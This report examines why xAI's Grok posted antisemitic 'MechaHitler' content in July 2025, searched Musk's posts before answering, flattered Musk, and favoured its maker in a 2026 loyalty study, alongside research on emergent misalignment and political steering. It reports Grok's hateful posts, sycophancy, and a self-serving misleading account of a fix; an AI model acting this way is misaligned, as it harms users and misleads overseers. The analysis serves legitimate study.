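None of the instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler. Grok could take some of its material from threads, but its training data must have included a good deal about Nazism, since it could explain what Hitler would do and why. Patrick Hall told NPR that the posts didn't surprise him, because companies initially train models on unfiltered text from the internet.

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) measured how much extremist text is in one such collection, Dolma, which is public and has about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Language models checked each document in a random sample of 200,000 against three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers. GPT-4o mini rechecked the documents the first models selected, and Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, read 30 of those that remained.

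She classed ten of the 30 as extremist and another six as hate speech. The rest included news articles about terrorism and political texts that she could not judge without more context. Since about half of the selected documents were extremist or hateful, the researchers estimate that the sample contained roughly 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from computer code, so at that rate it would contain about 2.5 million. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would still be hundreds of thousands.

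The estimate could also be too low, because nobody rechecked the documents the models did not flag. A more important limitation is that Dolma is not Grok's training data. The researchers think most general-purpose models were probably trained on many of the same web pages. Grok's training data also includes posts from X, but xAI hasn't said how much extremist text it removes.

Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing. The sample is tiny, and the definitions and the models that applied them could have affected the result. But it suggests a danger even if Musk is right that the left dominates the internet. The most extreme text could still come mainly from the right, and a model told to offend the politically correct might draw on that text.

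Pretraining can explain why Grok was able to write these posts, but not why it wrote them on July 8, because the model's pretraining was the same before and after that day. Removing extremist text from the training data might not have prevented the posts, because a model can learn what Hitler said and did from history books. xAI's statement that the language model was not at fault is therefore reasonable about what triggered the posts, but only partly true about where their content came from.

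### A whole character

Another hypothesis is that the prompt leads the model to imitate a type of person, as well as to express the opinions it associates with "politically incorrect." A model can write in many voices besides the helpful assistant's, even after post-training. If the prompt describes the model as blunt and unafraid to offend, the model may infer what kind of person would describe himself this way and write in that person's voice. It would then take on his jokes, enemies and favorite insults along with his opinions, although the developer asked only for bluntness.

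This would explain why Grok called itself MechaHitler. Someone who simply held more right-wing views wouldn't use that name, but an online troll might. A troll might also write sexual fantasies about a liberal commentator and defend his posts with "truth ain't always comfy", as Grok did. The Turkish posts fit this explanation less well. Grok insulted both Erdogan and Ataturk in them, which doesn't look like the work of a committed Nazi. It may have been acting as the same troll and insulting whoever came up, or just imitating rude Turkish users.

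This hypothesis is hard to separate from imitation, since the threads were full of trolls. One test would be to give Grok the revived instructions with polite threads on neutral subjects. If it still sounded like a troll, the instructions alone would be enough to produce the character, whereas polite replies would mean it had probably been copying the other users in the threads.

### Evidence from emergent misalignment

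Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, shows that models can adopt something like a whole character. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned language models on code with security holes and the models gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the harmful answers mostly disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The difference probably came from what each presentation implied about the person writing the code.

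That study also found a pattern corresponding to the character in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The pattern existed before any fine-tuning. Suppressing it during training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The character was evidently available from the start, and the training made the model use it. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), other researchers have found a "toxic persona" feature that predicts and controls the effect, and another group argues that models learn the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one.

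The training examples need not be harmful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions that favored free markets. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and never mentioned a party or a politician. The model still moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. On prompts that probed for hard-right views, its score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained to prefer country music reached 0.65. Another version, trained on only 62 right-leaning answers about business and finance, wrote that the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, a notorious antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve". Training on left-leaning economics answers also led to extreme output, including arguments for violent revolution.

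This research concerns training, but xAI says that only Grok's instructions changed in July, so the research supports the character hypothesis only by analogy. Graham and colleagues also found a reason to doubt how closely prompting resembles training. When they put five of the training examples into the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned, they reproduced most of fine-tuning's rightward shift on economics but little of it on other subjects. When they used a system prompt to assign the model a persona, its tone changed a lot, but its underlying ideology changed less coherently.

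Other evidence suggests that prompts can have larger effects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 paper which reports that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned without training. Grok also received stronger prompting than five examples about economics, since its input included instructions to be offensive and long threads of people being offensive.

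*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a case similar to MechaHitler, using models fine-tuned toward a Hitler persona. Without a system prompt, these models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases. Adding "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised this to 69%, while "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced it to zero. An instruction about tone that doesn't mention Hitler can therefore more than double how often such a character appears if the model has been trained to adopt it, but nobody has shown that Grok was. The rate of harmful answers to other questions ranged from 3% to 19% across system prompts, with no clear pattern, so a model that calls itself Hitler more often doesn't necessarily behave worse in general.

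### Overshoot, software fault or both

Overshoot occurs when a developer changes a model to move its answers toward a target and the change carries them past it. Showing this requires knowing where the answers started, where the developer wanted them and where they ended up, all on the same test. Suppose a test scores answers from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, and a developer wants to move a model from −3 to 0. If the model ends at +4, it has overshot by 4. If it ends at −1, the correction fell short. The deliberate change must also have caused the shift. If a separate mistake caused it, that is a fault rather than overshoot, even if the answers moved in the direction the developer wanted.

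xAI never gave its target as a position on any scale, and Musk wrote afterward about how hard the balance was to strike. But praise for Hitler was clearly past whatever xAI wanted, since it deleted the posts and apologized. The open question is which change took Grok there.

On xAI's account, most of what happened on Tuesday was a software fault, because nobody meant to restore the old instructions. The timing and Grok's quick recovery support this. The answer about Jewish executives is more likely to be overshoot. It came before the faulty update and after a change that Musk had publicly promised, and Grok endorsed a claim in it that it had called antisemitic a month earlier. But this was a single reply to a very leading question, so it is weak evidence of a general shift.

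Some of the posts, such as a rape fantasy and a false identification of a woman in a video, don't belong on a left-right scale. They look like side effects of telling Grok to be blunt and to match the people it is talking to.

The posts probably resulted from both an accidental fault and xAI's attempt to change Grok's politics, with the fault doing most of the damage. For 16 hours, an update accidentally revived old instructions that xAI had written, including one that told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct. The July 6 edit had a similar aim, so the update may in effect have applied the same correction twice. If the revived instructions had been unrelated to politics, Grok probably wouldn't have praised Hitler.

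xAI could test this by running the July 8 threads through the same model with the July 6 line alone, the revived instructions alone, both and neither. If the worst posts appeared only with both, neither the edit nor the fault would be a sufficient explanation. The company has the deleted posts, and it says it has already run experiments of this kind.

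## Why Grok looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of July 9, 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts. Within two days, users noticed that the new model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it answered a contested question. They could see this because Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which works through a question in steps, and the app lets users open a log of those steps and of the searches.

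### The question about Israel and Palestine

The data scientist Jeremy Howard was the first to document the searches, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). He asked Grok about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he bought a subscription and saw the same thing on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The log ran like this:

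1. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help because the topic was controversial.
2. It searched for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict".
3. It searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", a query that returns only posts from Musk's own account.
4. It noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was checking whether his views would guide the answer.
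5. It answered "Israel".

The searches had returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. The log doesn't show whether Musk's posts decided the answer. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and produced a long comparison table. In the column it headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality", Grok mostly took Israel's side, for instance by blaming Palestinian leaders' rejection of partition for prolonging the conflict. Grok might therefore have answered "Israel" without consulting Musk.

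But when another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". These are single runs of a model whose answers vary. A proper test would repeat the question many times, with and without access to Musk's posts.

Grok also searched for Musk's views on other subjects. The Decoder describes logs with explicit searches for his views on abortion and the First Amendment, and a log from TechCrunch's tests with the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". When someone asked for the best type of mango, Grok did not look for Musk's opinion. The Decoder concluded that Grok looked up his views only when it expected to make a political or social judgment.

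When the news agency AFP asked Grok whether we should colonize Mars, the chatbot began by looking at Musk's latest posts on the subject, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. This test is harder to classify than a question about abortion, where Musk has no special role. He runs a rocket company and has a good deal to do with whether anyone goes to Mars, so a human researcher might have looked at his posts too.

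### How it could happen without an instruction

Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treated the searches as proof that Musk was controlling the answers. It also reported that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had noticed Grok trying to hide them, and called this deliberate deception. Someone who read only Grok's answer, "Israel," would not have known where it had looked. But the app listed the searches in a log that users could open, so deliberate concealment seems unlikely.

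Searching only Musk's posts also went against Grok's known system prompt, which told it to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" for controversial questions that needed a search. Willison got Grok to print both its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, as the South Africa episode showed, but here nothing else suggested a hidden instruction either.

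Willison's best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's opinions without being instructed to. The prompt began by identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and the model had learned in training that Musk owns xAI. When asked what "you" think, Grok had no opinion to give, so it looked for the nearest substitute, which might be something that it or its owner had said before. This would explain why changing "you" to "one" made such a difference. It also fits a line from another user's log, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, in which Grok wrote that, since xAI had built it, "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

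On July 15, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". This explanation suited xAI because it presented the searches as accidental, but Willison had reached it independently four days earlier.

Experiments on other models show that a model's beliefs about who made it can affect its preferences. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models associated the names of AI companies with "good". The models favored the company that had made them, but the preference reversed when the researchers told them they were another company's model. Models told they were Kingo, an invented model from a nonexistent company called Ramp AI, favored Ramp AI. Training could not have taught them to do so,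 so the label alone must have been enough to create the preference. Ratings of chief executives also shifted, significantly in three of four comparisons, although fame also affected the ratings.

This explanation doesn't account for earlier versions of Grok, which presumably also had information about who made them but criticized Musk freely. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reported that when users asked that question in January 2025, Grok answered "no", with reasons that included misinformation and labor practices at his companies. Something about Grok 4 must have made it treat Musk's ownership as a reason to look up his opinions. The cause may have been its post-training, or just a stronger tendency to search when it lacked an answer.

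### The surname and the lines of July 15

xAI disclosed a second fault in the same statement. If a user asked for Grok's surname, the model had none to give, so it searched the internet. There it found a viral meme about the posts of July 8, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and it gave that as its name.

Grok made the same mistake in both cases. A user asked it about itself, neither the prompt nor the training supplied an answer, and it treated whatever the search returned as a fact about itself. The surname case also shows that Grok could keep giving a bad answer after xAI had removed the faulty instructions and deleted posts, because people were still writing about them and its searches could find what they wrote.

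xAI first responded with a note in Grok's prompt, where by July 13, according to The Decoder, a developer had written that forming preferences from the public remarks of Grok's makers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". Two days later, xAI added the lines reproduced in Willison (2025). The first begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and bars Grok from basing its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. The prompt also instructs Grok to "provide your own reasoned perspective" if asked about such preferences.

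The second line, aimed at the surname fault, covers questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. For these, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and Grok should rely on its own knowledge and values and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked". The line probably stops the joke from coming back, but it also instructs Grok not to search when a user wants it to look up accurate news reports about its own failures.

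The first line has a different weakness, in that it tells the model to give a perspective without saying where that perspective should come from. The model had searched for Musk's opinion because it had concluded that it had none of its own. xAI told it not to use his opinion, but still required it to give one.

A later prompt handles this better. xAI's public copy of its prompts was still out of date in September 2026, so the best evidence is a copy of the Grok 4.2 prompt dated February 17, 2026, in an archive kept by elifuzz (2026). In this version, if Grok can't answer a question about values itself, it should present the relevant perspectives without favoring any. A model with no opinion of its own can follow that instruction without adopting someone else's. The prompt still bans relying on Musk's beliefs, but the ban now applies to personal opinions on contentious topics that do "not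 require search", so questions that do require a search seem to fall outside it.

### What "the developer's intent" means

AI companies often want a model to do what its developer intends when the instructions don't cover a case. Grok's searches show that this can mean following the written instructions, what the model infers the developer wants, or the personal opinions of the developer's owner.

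For the question about Israel, Grok's written instructions called for a range of sources but didn't specify what xAI wanted from a one-word answer. Grok had to guess, and it apparently guessed that xAI wanted it to agree with Musk, whose opinions were public on X.

xAI said that this guess was wrong, but it wasn't a stupid one. Three weeks before the release, Musk had publicly rebuked Grok for its answer on political violence and promised to work on it. A new employee who had watched that might well have concluded that agreeing with Musk was part of the job. (Whether Grok 4 had learned anything from this episode is unknown.)

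"The developer's intent" is best understood as the policy that the company would endorse for a case if asked. The written instructions are usually the best available evidence of that policy, although they can express it badly, as xAI's lines about matching the tone of a thread did. Musk's opinion of Israel is evidence of how xAI wants Grok to answer only if xAI has decided that Grok should share his opinions, and according to the July 13 note, it has decided the opposite.

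When Musk calls one of Grok's answers "objectively false", he is giving his opinion on the facts, but as head of xAI he is also saying what he wants changed. He has enough control over the company to make agreeing with him official policy whenever he likes. A model that treated his complaints as guidance would sometimes correctly infer what its developer wanted, even when Musk had the facts wrong.

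### Praise for Musk in November 2025

The July lines barred Grok from adopting Musk's beliefs but didn't cover its opinion of Musk. In November, the week xAI released Grok 4.1, the @grok bot called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and "the single greatest person in modern history", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. When a user asked whether it would have drafted Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Musk as a quarterback in 1998, Grok chose Musk "without hesitation".

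Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me", and many of the replies disappeared. Some users were certainly trying to get ridiculous answers, but The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the prompts were open-ended. TechCrunch's *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) describes a reporter's tests that also count against Musk's explanation. When she asked whom Grok would send to bat, it repeatedly chose Musk over professional baseball players, but it chose the professional when she replaced Musk with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. If Grok generally flattered famous technologists or chose the funniest option, it should have favored Zuckerberg too.

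Grok did not favor Musk in every comparison. It answered that the sprinter Noah Lyles would beat him in a race and that Beyoncé sings better, and it chose the baseball star Shohei Ohtani over Musk.

The cause remains unclear. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found that Grok's private chatbot rated LeBron James's physique above Musk's, which suggests that something specific to the X version produced the wildest replies. The published prompts, updated three days earlier, did not obviously explain the behavior and still contained an instruction not to base responses on Musk's beliefs. TechCrunch noticed that Grok 4's prompt also still included the promise of a fix to the underlying model, four months after xAI first mentioned it.

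Some Grok models also showed a milder preference for Musk outside X. The nonprofit CivAI built a demonstration that puts the same multiple-choice questions to 20 models, including one about the model's favorite person among four technology executives and Mahatma Gandhi. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* reports that in ten runs, nearly every model chose Gandhi, including Grok 3, but Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 always chose Musk. Grok 4.1 Fast's stated reasons were that Musk had founded and led the company that built it, and that the choice fit its "core identity and purpose". These reasons are close to those in the July logs, but the model ran no search here, so a prompt forbidding searches could not have prevented the choice.

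### A 2026 test of loyalty to the company

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models criticize the companies that made them less harshly than other companies. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories. Their 25 prompts included requests for a summary and questions about whether to boycott the company. Other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favorably they treated the company.

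A simple average would mislead, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this model to the scores:

score = overall mean + model + story + judge + prompt + *θ*·*χ* + error

Each named term adjusts for one source of variation. For example, the story term accounts for how harshly models in general judge a given scandal. *χ* is +½ when the story is about the model's own company and −½ when it isn't, so *θ* is the extra favor a company's models show their maker. *θ* would be 1 if they were entirely favorable to their own company and entirely unfavorable to all the others, and 0 if they showed no partiality.

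xAI's models had the highest value, 0.148, which is roughly 0.6 points on the five-point scale. DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. There was no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Those models presumably have information about their makers too, so that information alone doesn't seem to produce the effect.

xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.183, while Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1 scored 0.130. The newest models were the least partial at all four companies whose models showed an effect. The lower scores might reflect progress, but Finke and Casper warn that newer models may also be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

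One of the stories was a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's views on Israel and Gaza. When asked how a user should treat xAI in light of the post, Grok 4.3 replied that no changes were needed because the searches were "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed, although it was users who had detected them. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favorable, so it isn't typical of Grok's answers. Only Claude models sometimes warned users that the model was discussing its own maker.

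The study measures loyalty to xAI, not agreement with Musk, and it doesn't show where the loyalty comes from. A company could train it in deliberately, or it could arise by accident, for example from training text in which employees speak well of their employer. For Grok, posts on X by Musk's admirers might have a similar effect. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model might come to protect its maker's reputation as a means to some goal of its own, though they have no direct evidence of this. Only the companies can inspect their training, so the researchers have invited them to investigate and publish what they find.

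## Changing the model itself: tutors, training data and experiments on steering

Musk came to believe that new instructions alone could not correct Grok. Maginative reported that on July 12, 2025, four days after the "MechaHitler" posts, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard to avoid both woke libtard cuck and mechahitler". In the same post, he blamed Grok's pretraining after hours of work on the system prompt. He expected xAI's next foundation model, V7, to be "much better" because the company was being more selective about its training data.

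xAI's apology, which appeared at about the same time, blamed revived instructions and said that the language model was not at fault. Both statements could be true. The instructions may have triggered the posts, while the model's training made it hard to find any wording that removed one kind of bad answer without producing another. But Musk's remedy is far slower than a prompt edit. On July 14 he explained that Grok 4, then five days old, was V6 and that xAI was still training V7, according to LatestLY's *Grok Major Improvement Coming* (2025).

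### The plan to rewrite the training text

Musk had announced a more ambitious plan on June 20, three days after his argument with Grok about political violence. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* reported that Grok would revise the whole body of human knowledge by filling gaps and removing mistakes, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite* (Ngo, 2025) quotes Musk's reason: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data."

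The next day, Musk asked X users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Outsiders don't know whether xAI used the replies, according to Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*

AI developers routinely select the text they train models on. Snoswell, who studies AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained up to six times more heavily on Wikipedia than on other collections because it considered Wikipedia better. This weighting changes how much each source influences the model without changing the documents.

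Rewriting is riskier, because the model doing it was trained on the same uncorrected text. The model also needs a standard for what counts as an error. In the week Musk announced the plan, he called Grok's answer on political violence "objectively false", although the data supported its conclusion. Grok might have deleted accurate figures if xAI had told it to correct the corpus by Musk's standards. Snoswell also reports that, according to Musk, xAI removes text written by language models from its training data for quality control. A corpus rewritten by Grok would consist entirely of such text.

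xAI doesn't seem to have announced that it ever carried out the plan, although it did later publish Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). That might help with engineering questions, but it is hard to see how it would change Grok's views on abortion. Outsiders can't check much of this. For instance, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* found that xAI's disclosures did not directly address how it uses data from Grok's users in training.

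### The tutors' instructions

xAI can change post-training much faster than it can change the corpus. The tutor documents that Business Insider obtained in early 2025 mentioned "cancel culture" as well as "woke ideology", according to Snoswell. They said that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but also that it should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

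The rules about opinions and debates are even-handed, but the topics Built In lists are all progressive. If tutors look for bias mainly in answers about feminism and socialism, they will correct more of Grok's left-leaning errors than its right-leaning ones, even if they judge each answer fairly.

The rules can also conflict. Suppose a user says vaccines cause autism. An accurate answer contradicts the user's belief, while one that doesn't may have to falsely present both sides as having merit. Most tutors would presumably choose accuracy. But if the user says immigration lowers wages, tutors with different politics may disagree about which side has merit, and the guidelines only require them to act on what they conclude. A tutor's own views therefore probably matter most on the questions where Grok's lean is most disputed.

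The worker who complained of training "the Maga version of ChatGPT" evidently thought the guidelines were partisan. One remark doesn't show what most tutors thought, or whether this worker followed the guidelines anyway.

xAI could separate the effect of its guidelines from that of tutors' own views by having a left-leaning and a right-leaning group of tutors each rate answers under two sets of guidelines. It could then train a copy of the same pretrained model on each of the four resulting sets of ratings. Comparing the copies would show whether the guidelines or the tutors' views had more effect. No such experiment on Grok is public.

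The New York Times found that Grok without its editorial prompt resembled ChatGPT and Gemini. This is weak evidence that the guidelines hadn't moved the model far by the summer of 2025, perhaps because political questions were a small part of the tutors' work. But the result could have been the same if the guidelines had canceled out a lean that the tutors would otherwise have added.

xAI has since replaced many of the people doing this work. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 workers as it cut back its team of generalist tutors, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Around the same time it tested tutors on subjects ranging from medicine to "personality and model behaviour" and "shitposters and doomscrollers", as Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reported. More than 100 workers responded to the message about the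 tests with questions and concerns. xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), xAI went on to recruit accountants, scientists and even comedians to train Grok, but had paused this hiring by June 2026. Days later, it put Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service, in charge of the training team, which still included hundreds of experts. Bloomberg, which saw the internal note, reported this in *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). xAI's rivals typically rely more on contractors from outside firms.

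The accountants and comedians who replaced the generalist tutors may well have different politics from them, but xAI hasn't published anything about its tutors' politics. It was also releasing new models during this period, so if a later Grok leans further right, the layoffs are only one possible cause.

### Where the lean arises

Musk blames pretraining for Grok's lean, but post-training may add to it. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model, which has only gone through pretraining, with its instruction-tuned version, which has also gone through post-training. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) compared three such pairs during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

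Researchers asked language models 100 times each to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B chose Biden 85 times, and the instruction-tuned version chose him every time. Mistral's Mixtral chose Biden 47 times in its base version and 100 times after instruction tuning. Both versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 chose Biden every time, so post-training could not have increased his votes.

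These votes may exaggerate how much post-training changed the model's politics. All 15 of base Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was listed first, which suggests it sometimes just picked the first option. Post-training could have raised Biden's total by making the model's answers depend more on the question, even if its politics stayed the same.

Potter and colleagues also asked the models to describe the candidates' policies on 45 topics, including their positive and negative effects. They scored the answers with a dictionary of positive and negative words and compared the tone for the two candidates. A larger gap means a tone more favorable to Biden:

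| Question | Gap in base models | Gap in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| What the policies are | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Their positive effects | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Their negative effects | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The share of the lean that comes from pretraining depends a good deal on the question. The base models already had about 70% of the gap found in the tuned models on the neutral questions, but only about 10% of it on the questions about negative effects.

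Post-training may matter more for criticism because it teaches models when to be cautious. Potter and colleagues found that their full set of 18 instruction-tuned models refused 35.6% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 16.9% of the same requests about Trump's.

The results agree with Rozado's tentative finding that the lean arises mainly in post-training, though three pairs of models from 2024 can't prove it and a word count is a crude measure of tone. The term "pretrained lean" therefore only partly describes what Musk was complaining about.

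It is less clear why post-training adds to the lean. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) suggest that models absorb the values of the people who rate their answers. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models. All eight leaned left on economics, scoring between −0.567 and −0.917 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and all were socially libertarian. But they did not compare models trained by different raters, so the results fit other explanations equally well.

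One alternative is that the lean comes from training models to be truthful. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Suyash Fulay and colleagues observed that such training itself produced a left-leaning bias. The models may have learned in pretraining that a careful, factual style often accompanies left-of-center views, and adopted the views along with the style, so the result doesn't mean that left-wing opinions are true. If truthfulness training does cause the lean, Grok could show some of it even with politically balanced tutors, since xAI says it wants Grok to seek the truth above all.

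Better pretraining data might still reduce the lean. But if xAI then applied the same post-training, some of the lean would probably return.

### Steering with a label

A company can change a model's political lean without knowing where it came from. Researchers use the term steerability for how far a model's answers move when someone instructs or trains it to change them. The largest controlled experiment on this, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), used seven models with public weights.

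The researchers took 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian from Ankara. Each model answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each person, choosing from four options ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and repeated the test. They collected more than 260 million answers in total.

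The table shows how far each label moved the average answer on the test's two scales, which run from −10 to +10. Positive numbers are moves to the right on the economic scale and toward authoritarian positions on the social scale.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
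| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, and moved the three large models by about seven points on social questions. The left-libertarian label usually had a smaller effect, which must be partly because the models started on the libertarian left and had less room to move further that way.

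Three of the small models moved right on economics when given a left-wing label, which a lack of room to move left can't explain. Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right with the left-libertarian label than with the right-authoritarian one. In American politics, "libertarian" usually describes someone who favors free markets, so perhaps the small models responded to that word and not to "left". The large models all moved in the direction of the label. Bernardelle and colleagues warn against treating this difference as a general law about size, because large and small models may also differ in their post-training.

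The labels didn't mention any particular issue, yet they changed answers on subjects from regulation to religion, so in that sense the change extended beyond the instruction. But the researchers used only one test, and it is widely available online, so the models may have seen its statements in training. It is also a forced-choice test, so it can't show whether the models would have written different essays.

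The same study contains evidence that a model's political lean is hard to change. When the descriptions had no added label, answers still fell mostly on the libertarian left, whether the models were playing coaches or historians. Business-related descriptions moved answers to the right on economics, but mostly through a limited set of statements, including ones on selling drinking water and treating land as a commodity.

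Small differences in the results should also be treated with some caution, because rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved Mistral 7B's average position by about 1.6 points, slightly more than the left-libertarian label did.

### Why other experiments find resistance

Bianchi and colleagues found much less movement than this. They used 200 yes-or-no questions on economic and personal freedom, and measured the difference between a model's answers after left-wing and right-wing prompting. Sample answers worked better than system prompts, and their effect grew steadily as the researchers went from one example to nine.

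In that experiment, a "yes" always favored more freedom. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions so that a "yes" favored less freedom, most models shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected. A model that had adopted a new ideology would have switched its answers when the questions were reversed. These models may have answered "yes" more often after one set of examples than after the other, regardless of what the question meant. The researchers suspect that similar questionnaires were in the models' training data.

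They therefore ran a final experiment, with nine sample answers and six languages, that mixed both kinds of question so that a habit of saying "yes" would tend to cancel out. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano still moved on both economic and personal freedom in every language. Most of the other models moved little, and mainly on personal freedom, whereas the earlier test with sample answers had moved economic answers most. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English.

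The same Llama model moved by five to seven points when Bernardelle and colleagues called it "right-authoritarian", but did not move at all when Löhr and colleagues asked it to answer as a man.

These results are compatible. The label "right-authoritarian" specifies the ideology to imitate, and the model's training data includes enough text to predict how someone with that ideology would answer. With nine sample answers, the model has to infer the ideology, and the fact that someone is a man reveals very little about his politics. The scales also differ. A change from "strongly agree" to "agree" shifts the score on the Political Compass, but it may not change a "yes" to a "no".

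So the evidence that a model's political lean is easy to change comes largely from role-play, and the evidence that it is hard to change comes from weaker hints. Bernardelle and colleagues chose their labels to find the limits of what a model could be made to say, but a model, like an actor, can play a fascist convincingly without becoming one. A developer could put such a label in the system prompt permanently, but xAI presumably doesn't want Grok to play an authoritarian in every conversation. It wants a moderate change in Grok's ordinary answers, which is harder to get and which neither experiment measured directly.

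Across the two studies, model size doesn't predict very well how far a model will move. Larger models generally moved further in response to labels, but in the experiments with yes-or-no questions, Google's tiny Gemma 2 2B moved more than GPT-4.1. A model's reaction to irrelevant details can also be hard to predict. Löhr and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash moved 0.61 to the right on economics, on their scale from −1 to +1, when told to answer as a white person, though it still ended up left of center. GPT-4.1 mini moved 0.49 to the right when the researchers gave it the test in Czech, with no instruction about politics.

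### Training for consistency

Further training changes a model's ordinary answers more directly because it changes the weights. Phan and colleagues used it to reduce what they call covert political bias, which means treating matching requests about the two sides differently without stating a political opinion. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead criticized particular practices and movements.

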